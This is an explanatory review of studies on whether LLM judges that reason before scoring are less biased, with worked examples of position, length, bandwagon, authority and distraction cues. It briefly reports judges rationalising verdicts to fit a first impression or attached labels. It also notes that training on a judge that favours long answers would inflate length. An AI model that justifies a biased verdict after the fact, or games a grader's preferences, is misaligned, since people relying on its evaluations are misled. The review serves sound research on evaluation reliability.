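# Does reasoning before scoring make LLM judges less biased?

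## What are LLM judges, reasoning before scoring and judge bias?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually the answers of other language models. It receives a question with one or more answers and returns a score or a choice. Researchers adopted LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count word overlap with a reference text, which works badly when a question has many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), one of the founding papers, listed as advantages that LLM judges can grade at scale and explain their grades.

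LLM judges are used to score models on benchmarks and to provide the reward in training, where the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes a project that used GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, for both. In training, it checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted fraction of criteria met, minus penalties. It then graded the trained model on 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. If the judge favoured long answers, training would push the model towards longer answers, and the extra length would then look like progress in the evaluation.

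Many LLM judges now write out reasoning before giving a verdict. Whether this makes the verdicts less biased depends partly on how the judge came to reason and on what counts as bias.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10. A pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one, though some prompts also allow a tie. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, a paper from Meta on training judges, write the two formats like this:

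- Pairwise: (x, a, b) → (t, y)
- Pointwise: (x, a) → (t, s)

Here x is the instruction, a and b are answers, t is the judge's reasoning, y is the verdict and s is a score. A pointwise judge is given only one answer at a time, so it cannot favour whichever answer comes first.

It is less clear whether pairwise or pointwise judging holds up better against other irrelevant features. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used pairwise judging for most of their tests because, they argued, a single score given without a reference answer drifts easily with context. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that pairwise verdicts flipped more often than pointwise scores when answers were made more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This result probably deserves more weight because it was measured, whereas Ye and colleagues were mostly explaining a design choice. However,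 Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite work in which pairwise verdicts agree better with human graders, which is a large part of why the format remains so common.

### Three routes to reasoning

The simplest way to get a judge to reason before scoring is to prompt an ordinary model to write an explanation before its verdict, or to go through the answers criterion by criterion. One prompt that Ye and colleagues tried tells the judge to first solve the question itself, step by step, and then compare the answers with its solution.

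Another route is to use a general reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, which its developers did not build for judging but which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen 3 models both ways with the same prompt. Using the same model makes the comparison easier.

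Finally, developers can train a model to reason as a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues gave a model pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. The model wrote its reasoning and a verdict, and they rewarded it when the verdict was right. *RightDiff* (2026) lists several other judges trained similarly, including RM-R1 and JudgeLRM.

A conventional reward model, which *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative, takes a question and an answer and outputs a score without writing any text. It can be biased like any other judge, but it has no reasoning to switch on or off.

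Prompting a judge to reason is a better test of whether reasoning reduces bias than training it to reason, because a prompt adds only text. A judge with special training has also seen thousands of graded pairs, so if it is less biased, the reasoning may not be the cause.

### Bias and error

The cleanest definition of judge bias comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, which introduces a test set called JudgeBiasBench. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of answers R and a context C, meaning whatever else surrounds the answers in the prompt. Ideally its verdict depends only on Q, how well each answer does the task:

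J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)})

Real judges look more like this:

J(I, R, C) = f({Q(I, Rᵢ)}, {Zᵢ}, C)

Z stands for features of an answer that are irrelevant to the task, such as length, tone or formatting. A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically shifts its verdicts while Q stays fixed.

Judge error differs from bias in that the judge gets Q itself wrong because it lacks knowledge or skill. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question about the square root of 36. One answer is 6, and the other is 7, on the grounds that 7 times 7 makes 36. A judge that picks 7 has missed an arithmetic mistake, and it can do so without being influenced by any irrelevant feature. Their other example asks what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The good answer explains that the awkwardness remained. The bad one says the speaker tried to start a conversation, presumably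 through confusion with the phrase "break the ice". Earlier benchmarks counted both kinds of failure as biases, under names like "fallacy oversight" and "familiar knowledge".

The distinction matters for reasoning judges because working through the arithmetic should reduce errors like the one with the square root. The judge's accuracy would then rise even if its bias toward long answers stayed the same.

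Keeping Q fixed is harder in practice than the formula suggests. For features of style, Zhou and colleagues had one Gemini model rewrite the answers and a stronger one check that the originally better answer was still better, then discarded the pairs that failed. This is sensible, but it means that an LLM judge checked part of a test for LLM judges. Some of the cues may also be relevant to which answer is better. If 90% of people prefer an answer, a reasonable person would give that some weight. Doing so counts as a bias in these experiments because the researchers made up the 90% figure and did not say so in the prompt.

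### Six common biases

Suppose the question is which number is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. Answer A is 0.9, which is right, and answer B is 0.11. Each example below, adapted from Zhou and colleagues or Ye and colleagues, could lead an LLM judge to pick B.

| Bias | What sways the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The place of an answer in the prompt | B wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second |
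| Length | The length of an answer | B opens with a phrase about a detailed examination of the decimal values |
| Distraction | An irrelevant detail | The prompt mentions that the author of B loves pasta |
| Bandwagon | A claim about majority opinion | The prompt states that 90% of people believe B is better |
| Authority | A citation or an expert's name | B cites an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* |
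| Identity | The supposed author of an answer | The prompt labels B "GPT-4" and A "Llama-7B" |

Papers use different names for these biases. Length bias is often called "verbosity bias", and Ye and colleagues call identity bias "compassion fade". Jayarao and colleagues use "identity" as in the table, with labels such as "ChatGPT" and "Human Expert", and reserve "diversity" for cues about gender, race or health. The distraction and bandwagon cues go back at least to *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which included the sentence "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" in its prompts to the judge.

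Some of these biases run in different directions in different judges. Most judges favour longer answers, but some of the models that Ye and colleagues tested marked padded answers down. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. They also cite a case in which ChatGPT, acting as judge, ranked Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, above ChatGPT itself only because Vicuna's answers came second.

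Newer models still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose, GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by picking the same slot both times on 24% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the highest. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text.

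### How researchers measure bias

Most studies use some of the following four measures. For pair i of N, let y*ᵢ be the better answer (usually according to human labels), yᵢ the judge's choice, ŷᵢ its choice after the researchers add a biasing cue, and y′ᵢ its choice after they swap the order of the answers. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

- Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = y*ᵢ]
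- Accuracy after the cue = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = y*ᵢ]
- Robustness rate = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]
- Position consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ]

The formulas for robustness rate and position consistency do not include y*. Suppose a judge sees each of ten answer pairs once unchanged, once with a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer, and once in the opposite order without that sentence.

| Pairs | As it is | With the cue | Order swapped |
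|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right |
| 4, 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8, 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

The judge is right on pairs 1 to 7 of the ten, so its accuracy is 0.7. With the cue, it is right only on pairs 1 to 5, and its accuracy falls to 0.5. The cue changes its choice on pairs 6 and 7 but not on the other eight, so its robustness rate is 0.8. Swapping the order changes its choice on pairs 4, 5, 7 and 10, so its position consistency is 0.6.

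The judge got pairs 8 and 9 wrong every time, yet both pairs raise its robustness rate and its position consistency. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score a perfect 1.0 on both measures, because neither the order of the answers nor the claim about the majority would change its choice. If the longer answer were the worse one in all ten pairs, the judge's accuracy would be zero.

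Real judges can show a milder form of this problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly (a test-retest score of 0.992, the highest in the study). It was also among the judges with the most position bias, and its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, was the third lowest. A judge that reliably picks the same slot looks very stable as long as the answers stay in the same order.

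Some studies therefore use stricter measures. On two of their benchmarks, Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The invented judge is right in both orders on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it scores 0.4. Zhou and colleagues use a "bias sensitivity rate", the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. For the invented judge, that is two out of seven, or about 0.29.

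Random variation in verdicts also makes bias harder to measure. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a setting where the same prompt can produce different verdicts, and checked how often each judge repeated its verdict with no cue added. On pairs drawn from human-preference datasets, GPT-4-Turbo did so 85.6% of the time. Its robustness rate against fake citations, on pairs from the same pool, was 84.6%. The small gap suggests that the citations made hardly any difference, although the robustness rate alone would suggest that they swayed the judge on about one pair in seven.

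### Two hypotheses about reasoning

The argument for reasoning before scoring is that a judge that must answer at once has to rely on readily available cues, such as length, order and a confident tone. If it first checks the facts and compares the answers point by point, it has a better basis for its verdict and less need of those cues. Jayarao and colleagues explain their results with thinking mode in roughly this way, saying that a preliminary reasoning step seems to help the judge disregard features such as length and order. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from JudgeBiasBench.

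The rival hypothesis is that the model already favours one answer before it writes anything, and its reasoning mostly justifies that preference. If the preference came from a surface cue, reasoning would leave the bias in place and make the verdict seem better supported.

There is some evidence that models can work this way. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the probabilities that a model gives to each option without reasoning as a stand-in for its prior belief B. They then split the process into two steps:

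P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The model's prior belief can distort both the reasoning it writes and the answer it draws from that reasoning. The study looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, less of which explained why the other options were wrong, and it more often supported the answer it had favoured at the start. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.0% on these questions but rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where there is something to calculate.

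This result is only suggestive, because the models were small and were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested judges more directly in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They kept pairs of summaries fixed, changed only the labels attached to them, and found that judges rationalised in line with the labels, which they call rationalization bias.

Both hypotheses could be partly true. Reasoning might correct a weak first impression and reinforce a strong one, or help with a maths answer and do little for a poem. But they predict different results when the same judge runs with and without reasoning. If reasoning makes the judge examine the content instead of relying on surface cues, robustness rate and position consistency should rise, most of all where the judge can check the answers. If reasoning only elaborates on the first impression, surface cues should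 change about as many verdicts as before, and the judge should give better-sounding reasons for its verdicts.

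## Does asking an ordinary model to explain before scoring reduce its bias?

The evidence for asking an ordinary chat model to explain before scoring is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Explanations often help a judge choose between two answers, but they do not reliably reduce position bias. In one comparison, they increased most judges' preference for longer answers.

### Early practice

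*G-Eval* (2023) had GPT-4 work through a chain of thought and then fill in a form with its scores. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper first released in 2023, used an LLM's preferences in place of human ones to train other models. The researchers prompted the judge twice. The first prompt showed it two candidate answers and asked it to explain which was better. The second repeated the question, added the explanation, and ended with a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers then measured the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the judge's next token.

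The gains were small. With a basic prompt, explaining first raised the agreement of PaLM 2 L, the largest judge, with human preferences between summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With more detailed instructions, agreement rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, explaining first raised agreement by just over a percentage point with the basic prompt and by almost nothing with the detailed one.

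Explaining first didn't eliminate position bias either. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, PaLM 2 L still picked the same slot on 18% of pairs, and the smallest model, PaLM 2 XS, did so on 56%, even though both models explained before choosing. There are no matching figures without the explanation, so it may have helped somewhat. The researchers dealt with position bias by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

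### One rationale out of many

A judge could write many different explanations of the same answer, and they would not all lead to the same score. If x is the prompt, t a possible rationale and v the verdict, the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the rationales the judge might write:

p(v | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(v | x, t)

A judge that writes one rationale and then gives its score uses only one term of this sum. Suppose that it is scoring answers A and B separately, and that for each of them it might write one of three rationales:

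| Rationale | Score it leads to | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a fault | 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Finds the answer sound | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Points out a particular strength | 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both answers, so comparing modes gives a tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, is 7.2 for A and 6.8 for B, so comparing means captures the judge's slight preference for A.

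If the judge always writes its most likely rationale, it gives both answers a 7 and the difference disappears. If it draws one rationale at random for each answer, it scores A higher 45% of the time, B higher 13% of the time, and both the same 42% of the time. Taking the mean score after the rationale does not help much, because by then nearly all the probability is on the one score the rationale supports.

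A judge that scores immediately does not calculate this sum either. The probabilities it assigns to the scores may be poor, but they can still reflect some of the uncertainty that a single rationale removes.

Lee and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, sampling several rationales and averaging the verdicts, and found that it lowered agreement with humans. The extra rationales may have been worse, because they were sampled with settings that allow less likely text, whereas the single rationale was the model's most likely text. The formula shows what information is lost by using a single rationale, but it does not guarantee that recovering that information is worthwhile.

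### Mean, mode and sharpening

G-Eval and Lee and colleagues both described advantages of the mean, but neither compared it with the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two, with and without an explanation before the score. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to evaluate text. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and from the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human graders agreed.

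Each judge scored individual answers from 1 to 9 (pointwise scoring). It also compared pairs of answers, both by scoring the two in the same prompt (pairwise scoring) and by choosing the better one (pairwise ranking). The researchers ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The prompts with and without an explanation were otherwise nearly the same, so this is a fairly clean test of the explanation's effect.

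The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and test set. Ties account for most of the gap. When Llama scored pointwise without an explanation, it gave both answers the same most likely score on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the right answer still had the higher mean 69% of the time.

When the two scoring formats used the mean, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. This held in nine of ten cases each for Llama and Prometheus, but only six of ten each for GPT-4o and Mistral. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to sharpening, in which the explanation concentrates the judge's probability on fewer scores. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's pointwise scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

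How much this matters depends on how one reads the score. These are the pointwise results on RewardBench:

| Judge | Reading | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mode | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mode | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% |

For GPT-4o, explaining first seems to help slightly with the mode and hurt slightly with the mean. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the explanation added 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Someone who reads only the printed score would therefore see little of the harm from explaining first.

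In pairwise ranking, by contrast, models were mostly more accurate when they explained first. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information. GPT-4o did better without an explanation on RewardBench and better with one on MT-Bench.

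All of these results concern accuracy, not bias. They also come from only one explanation prompt per format, which asked for a short explanation. A prompt that tells the judge to solve the problem first might do better, particularly in maths.

### Position bias

Wang and colleagues also measured position bias directly by comparing each judge's preference in one order with its preference in the other. They report the average size of the shift and the average of its square, which gives more weight to large shifts.

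To see why both matter, suppose a judge gives each of ten pairs a preference from 0 (certain of B) to 1 (certain of A). If swapping the order moves one preference from 0 to 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average shift and the average squared shift are both 0.1. If the swap instead moves all ten preferences by 0.1, the average shift is still 0.1, but the average squared shift is only 0.01.

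When GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, its average shift was 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without, so by that measure explaining made no difference. But its average squared shift was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. With an explanation, the average shift and average squared shift were almost equal, which implies that nearly every shift was a complete reversal, affecting roughly one pair in twelve. Without an explanation, the total shift was about the same, but it was made up of smaller shifts across more pairs.

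This is what we would expect from sharpening, where a slight lean towards the first answer leads the model to write a rationale favouring it and then give a confident verdict. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels small shifts and leaves a usable preference, but if the verdict reverses completely when the order is swapped, the result is a tie.

Llama did worse on both measures when it explained its pairwise scores. On RewardBench, its average shift rose from 0.163 to 0.199 and its average squared shift rose from 0.066 to 0.125. But explaining did not always make results worse. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's average shift in ranking fell from 0.132 to 0.108 when it gave an explanation.

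In one of their experiments, an intermediate step made the judge less biased but also less accurate. GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench answers at once, either directly or after comparing them two at a time. The correlation between an answer's place in the prompt and GPT-4o's judgment of it was 0.056 for the direct ranking and 0.041 for the ranking that followed the comparisons. Accuracy was 86.8% for the direct ranking and 83.7% after the comparisons. Comparing answers in pairs is not quite the same as writing an explanation, however.

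Evidence from a task other than judging also suggests that explaining can worsen position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. They estimated position bias as a constant added to the appeal of whichever portfolio came first. In four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the estimate was larger with chain of thought, and in Llama 3.1 it rose from 0.172 to 2.628. If both figures are in log-odds, like the paper's main estimates, the chance of choosing the first of two identical portfolios would rise from about 54% to about 93%.

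That is a huge change, but it should carry little weight here, because choosing a portfolio is a matter of taste, whereas one of the answers a judge compares is usually better. Sharpening could also inflate the estimate. Once a model has written down a position, every factor will show a larger effect in log-odds, including the factors that should influence its choice.

### Style and length

Soumik (2026) made the widest comparison of prompts in *Judging the Judges*, a separate study from the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title. Soumik compared nine strategies, including the baseline, on five judges between April and June 2025. The strategy closest to the question required judges to give an explicit step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

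The test is weaker than it sounds because the baseline prompt also asked for some reasoning, so it measures only the effect of asking for more explanation. Google also trained two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to think before answering, so the extra instruction may have made little difference to them.

Style bias was the largest bias at baseline and the one that step-by-step analysis reduced most. Soumik showed the judges the same content in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0. Step-by-step analysis lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both scores are still well above the human score of about 0.14, though that comes from only two people judging 30 pairs. The improvement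 did not hold under a combined strategy that added a scoring rubric and judged each pair in both orders. Claude then scored 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74.

To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The MT-Bench score is agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Each cell in the table gives the baseline result, then the result with step-by-step analysis.

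| Judge | MT-Bench | LLMBar | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 65.2% | 74.0% → 87.0% | −0.12 → +0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.4% | 73.4% → 76.4% | −0.04 → +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 66.0% | 66.5% → 70.5% | +0.44 → +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 65.5% | 80.0% → 83.0% | +0.24 → +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.2% | 83.5% → 83.5% | +0.40 → +0.40 |

The LLMBar column is the best evidence for explaining first, because LLMBar tests whether a judge can resist superficial appeal, which is close to testing whether it is unbiased. But only Claude's gains on LLMBar and MT-Bench were statistically significant.

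Meanwhile, four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer. This arguably reduced Claude's bias, because its slight preference for short answers became an even slighter preference for long ones. GPT-4o went from almost neutral to clearly favouring padding, a net swing of about 15 verdicts out of 50. Soumik suggests the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. That seems plausible, since a judge that goes through an answer point by point will find more points in a long one. With so few pairs, though, the smaller changes could easily be noise.

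When both answers were identical and the judge could declare a tie, no judge's position score exceeded 0.04 at baseline, which left little position bias to reduce. Position bias is a bigger problem when the answers differ. Soumik's position-swap strategy, which recorded a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts, raised GPT-4o's ties on MT-Bench from 4% to 21%.

The combined strategy used the same rule with more reasoning, and Claude's ties fell from 33% under the plain swap to 12%. The full counts suggest that this happened because Claude was calling fewer ties before the two orders were compared. It called ties on 24% of pairs at baseline and only 4% with step-by-step analysis, and running both orders added eight or nine points in either case. Soumik instead takes the drop as a sign that stronger prompts make verdicts more consistent across orders. For the other four judges,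 the combined strategy produced about as many ties as the plain swap, or slightly more.

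## Do reasoning models judge with less bias than their non-reasoning counterparts?

In matched comparisons from 2025, reasoning models were usually somewhat less biased judges than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their advantage was large on questions they could solve themselves, such as maths problems, but smaller and less reliable on other questions.

The two main studies' results are more alike than their summaries suggest. Jayarao and colleagues concluded that thinking makes a judge more robust to every bias they tested. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from Wang, Zhang and Choi, concluded in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models remain susceptible to bias and tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion.

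### Switching thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test pairs came from RewardBench, whose categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning (maths and code).

They tested bias only in the 4B model, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. To test position bias, they swapped the order of the two answers. The bandwagon, identity and diversity cues were each a single sentence that claimed 90% of people preferred one assistant, gave it a name, or mentioned a demographic group. The distraction was a few sentences about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. To test length bias, they had another model pad the worse answer.

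This is how often the verdict stayed the same:

| Bias | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Bandwagon | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Identity | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Diversity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Distraction | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Length | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the cues. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed by chance, but the animal-shelter text gives a rough idea, because it has no bearing on which answer is better. It changed 10.8% of verdicts without thinking and 6.2% with it. The claim about 90% of people changed 13.4% and 8.2%, which is only 2.6 and 2.0 percentage points more. Thinking therefore seems mostly to have made verdicts less likely to change by chance.

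The evidence for a real reduction is stronger for position bias, where the share of changed verdicts fell from 16.6% to 8.7%. The length result is harder to interpret because the paper labels the figures as consistency in the text but as accuracy in the table's caption. If the length figure is accuracy, thinking could have raised it without making the judge any less sensitive to padding.

The averages also hide large differences between categories. The next table compares the change in accuracy with the average change in consistency over the first five biases. (The researchers tested length only on Chat Hard and Reasoning.)

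| Category | Accuracy, in points | Consistency, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Chat Hard | +18.7 | +4.8 |
| Safety | +3.5 | +2.1 |
| Reasoning | +19.0 | +13.0 |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement in consistency came from maths and code. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, thinking raised consistency on Reasoning from 76.4% to 96.4%, while consistency on Chat was 95.25% with or without thinking. Chat Hard was the exception, because thinking made the judge much more accurate there but not much more consistent.

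Not every figure improved, although the paper describes the gains as consistent across all biases and categories. With thinking on, consistency under the identity labels fell from 97.7% to 96.9% on Chat and from 85.7% to 83.7% on Chat Hard. Under the diversity cue, it fell by about a tenth of a point on Chat. These drops are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that thinking does little to stop a famous name from swaying the judge when the task requires no calculation.

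Thinking also did little for a judge that was already too weak. It raised the 0.6B model's accuracy on Chat Hard from 44.5% to 46.6%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. On Safety, the 4B model did better with a detailed rubric and no thinking (95.3%) than with thinking and no rubric (87.7%). Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to safety judgments being largely a matter of applying a policy, which the rubric spells out.

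### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

Wang and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which belong to the same family. The second was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs (the "distilled" model below) and the original Llama 3.3 70B. They also used GPT-4o as a non-reasoning judge. The reasoning model in each pair had extra training as well as extra reasoning, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching thinking on and off in a single model.

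Half the tests used four preference datasets (Emerton-DPO, Orca-DPO, Py-DPO for Python code, and Truthy-DPO), which contain pairs of answers with the better one labelled. The other half used factual multiple-choice questions with ten options each, in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. These questions are closer to an exam than to judging, because the model only has to pick the right option.

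#### Bandwagon

The researchers added a sentence claiming that most people favoured the wrong answer. Each cell gives accuracy before and after.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 70% → 25% | 73% → 37% | 75% → 19% | 73% → 29% |
| Orca-DPO | 78% → 42% | 71% → 54% | 67% → 35% | 70% → 35% |
| Py-DPO | 75% → 45% | 74% → 58% | 85% → 55% | 65% → 53% |
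| Truthy-DPO | 62% → 43% | 63% → 50% | 68% → 40% | 62% → 42% |

V3 lost more than R1 on all four datasets, with an average loss of 32.5 percentage points against R1's 20.5. The distilled model lost 27.8 points against Llama's 36.5, although it did slightly worse than Llama on Orca-DPO. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that reasoning models show no improvement in robustness, and highlight R1's fall from 73% to 37% on one dataset.

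Reasoning is not enough to prevent bias, and which company trained the model mattered more than whether it reasoned. R1, a reasoning model, scored well below chance on Emerton-DPO, while GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, lost only 7 points on average.

On the factual questions, the same cue changed fewer of R1's answers than of V3's. R1's robustness rate was 0.82 in both maths and chemistry, against 0.76 and 0.74 for V3. The distilled model did worse than Llama in both subjects (0.48 against 0.64 in maths, and 0.47 against 0.55 in chemistry). The history and psychology results are probably not usable. Both reasoning models have the same figures for the two subjects, which looks like a copying error. R1 also scored 82% in history before the cue, well above the 69% to 74% it scored in the other tests.

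#### Authority

A false appeal to authority had little effect on the preference datasets. In the factual tests it did a lot of damage:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% | 41% → 29% | 57% → 38% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% | 40% → 20% | 40% → 38% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% | 69% → 52% | 61% → 29% |
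| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% | 76% → 70% | 71% → 45% |

R1 lost 3 points in maths and 13 in chemistry, while V3 lost 27 and 31. In history and psychology, the two lost about the same amount. The distilled model lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, while Llama lost 17 and 6, so the reasoning model was more biased in those subjects.

#### Position

On Emerton-DPO, V3 picked the better answer 39% of the time when it came first and 93% when it came second. R1 picked it 60% and 85% of the time, respectively. Averaged over the four preference datasets, the gap between the two positions was 34.5 points for V3 and 11 for R1.

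This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that reasoning models consistently prefer the last answer. R1 did prefer it, but V3 preferred it about three times as strongly, and the distilled model favoured the first answer on Orca-DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat earlier text as intermediate reasoning and later text as the conclusion, which led them to propose superficial reflection bias. They attribute V3's similar behaviour to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

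Position affected R1's answers less when it could find the answer itself. In chemistry, R1 scored 92% when the right option came first and 91% when the right option came last, while V3 scored 57% and 37%. The distilled model's results in this test look unreliable. It got about 30% of the history questions right, and only 5% of the psychology questions when the right option came last, although it had scored 61% and 71% on those subjects before the authority cue was added.

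#### Distraction

The distraction results support the paper's summary better. An irrelevant sentence about an answer mostly made the judges less likely to choose that answer. On Emerton-DPO, V3's accuracy was 40% when the sentence was about the better answer and 90% when it was about the worse one. For R1 the figures were 56% and 82%, and for the distilled model 74% and 71%. On factual questions, distraction changed R1's accuracy by at most 4 points and V3's by at most 8.

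### Three remedies

Wang and colleagues then tried three ways to make the judges less biased. The first was a system prompt that warned against each of the four biases, for instance by telling the judge to make up its own mind before considering what others think. The second gave the judge five worked examples for each bias, each explaining why the cue should not matter. The third was a short instruction that named no particular bias and told the judge to reflect on its reasoning, check for bias and correct any it found.

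They tested the remedies on Truthy-DPO and chemistry, which they said had shown the greatest vulnerability. But for bandwagon bias, Truthy-DPO had the smallest average fall of the four preference datasets, at 17 points, compared with 38 on Emerton-DPO.

The table gives average accuracy over all five judges, with the misleading cue present throughout.

| Test | No remedy | Targeted prompt | Worked examples | Self-reflection |
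|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, Truthy-DPO | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| Authority, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

The worked examples look like the best remedy on Truthy-DPO, but the improvement is suspiciously large. The five judges averaged 64% without a false majority and 74% with both the false majority and the worked examples. All five scored higher than they had originally, but removing a bias should only return accuracy to its original level.

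One possible explanation is that the judges learned to go against the cue. The cue always supports a wrong answer in the published bandwagon and authority examples, and it did in the test too. When there are only two answers, a judge that rejects whatever the crowd prefers will then always be right. Ruling this out would require test cases in which the majority prefers the better answer. The examples may also have made the judges better at the task itself, but the paper reports no results for the remedies without the cues.

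The results in chemistry were erratic. With worked examples, Llama's accuracy under the bandwagon cue rose from 43% to 81%, more than double the 35% it had scored with no cue. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% to 30%.

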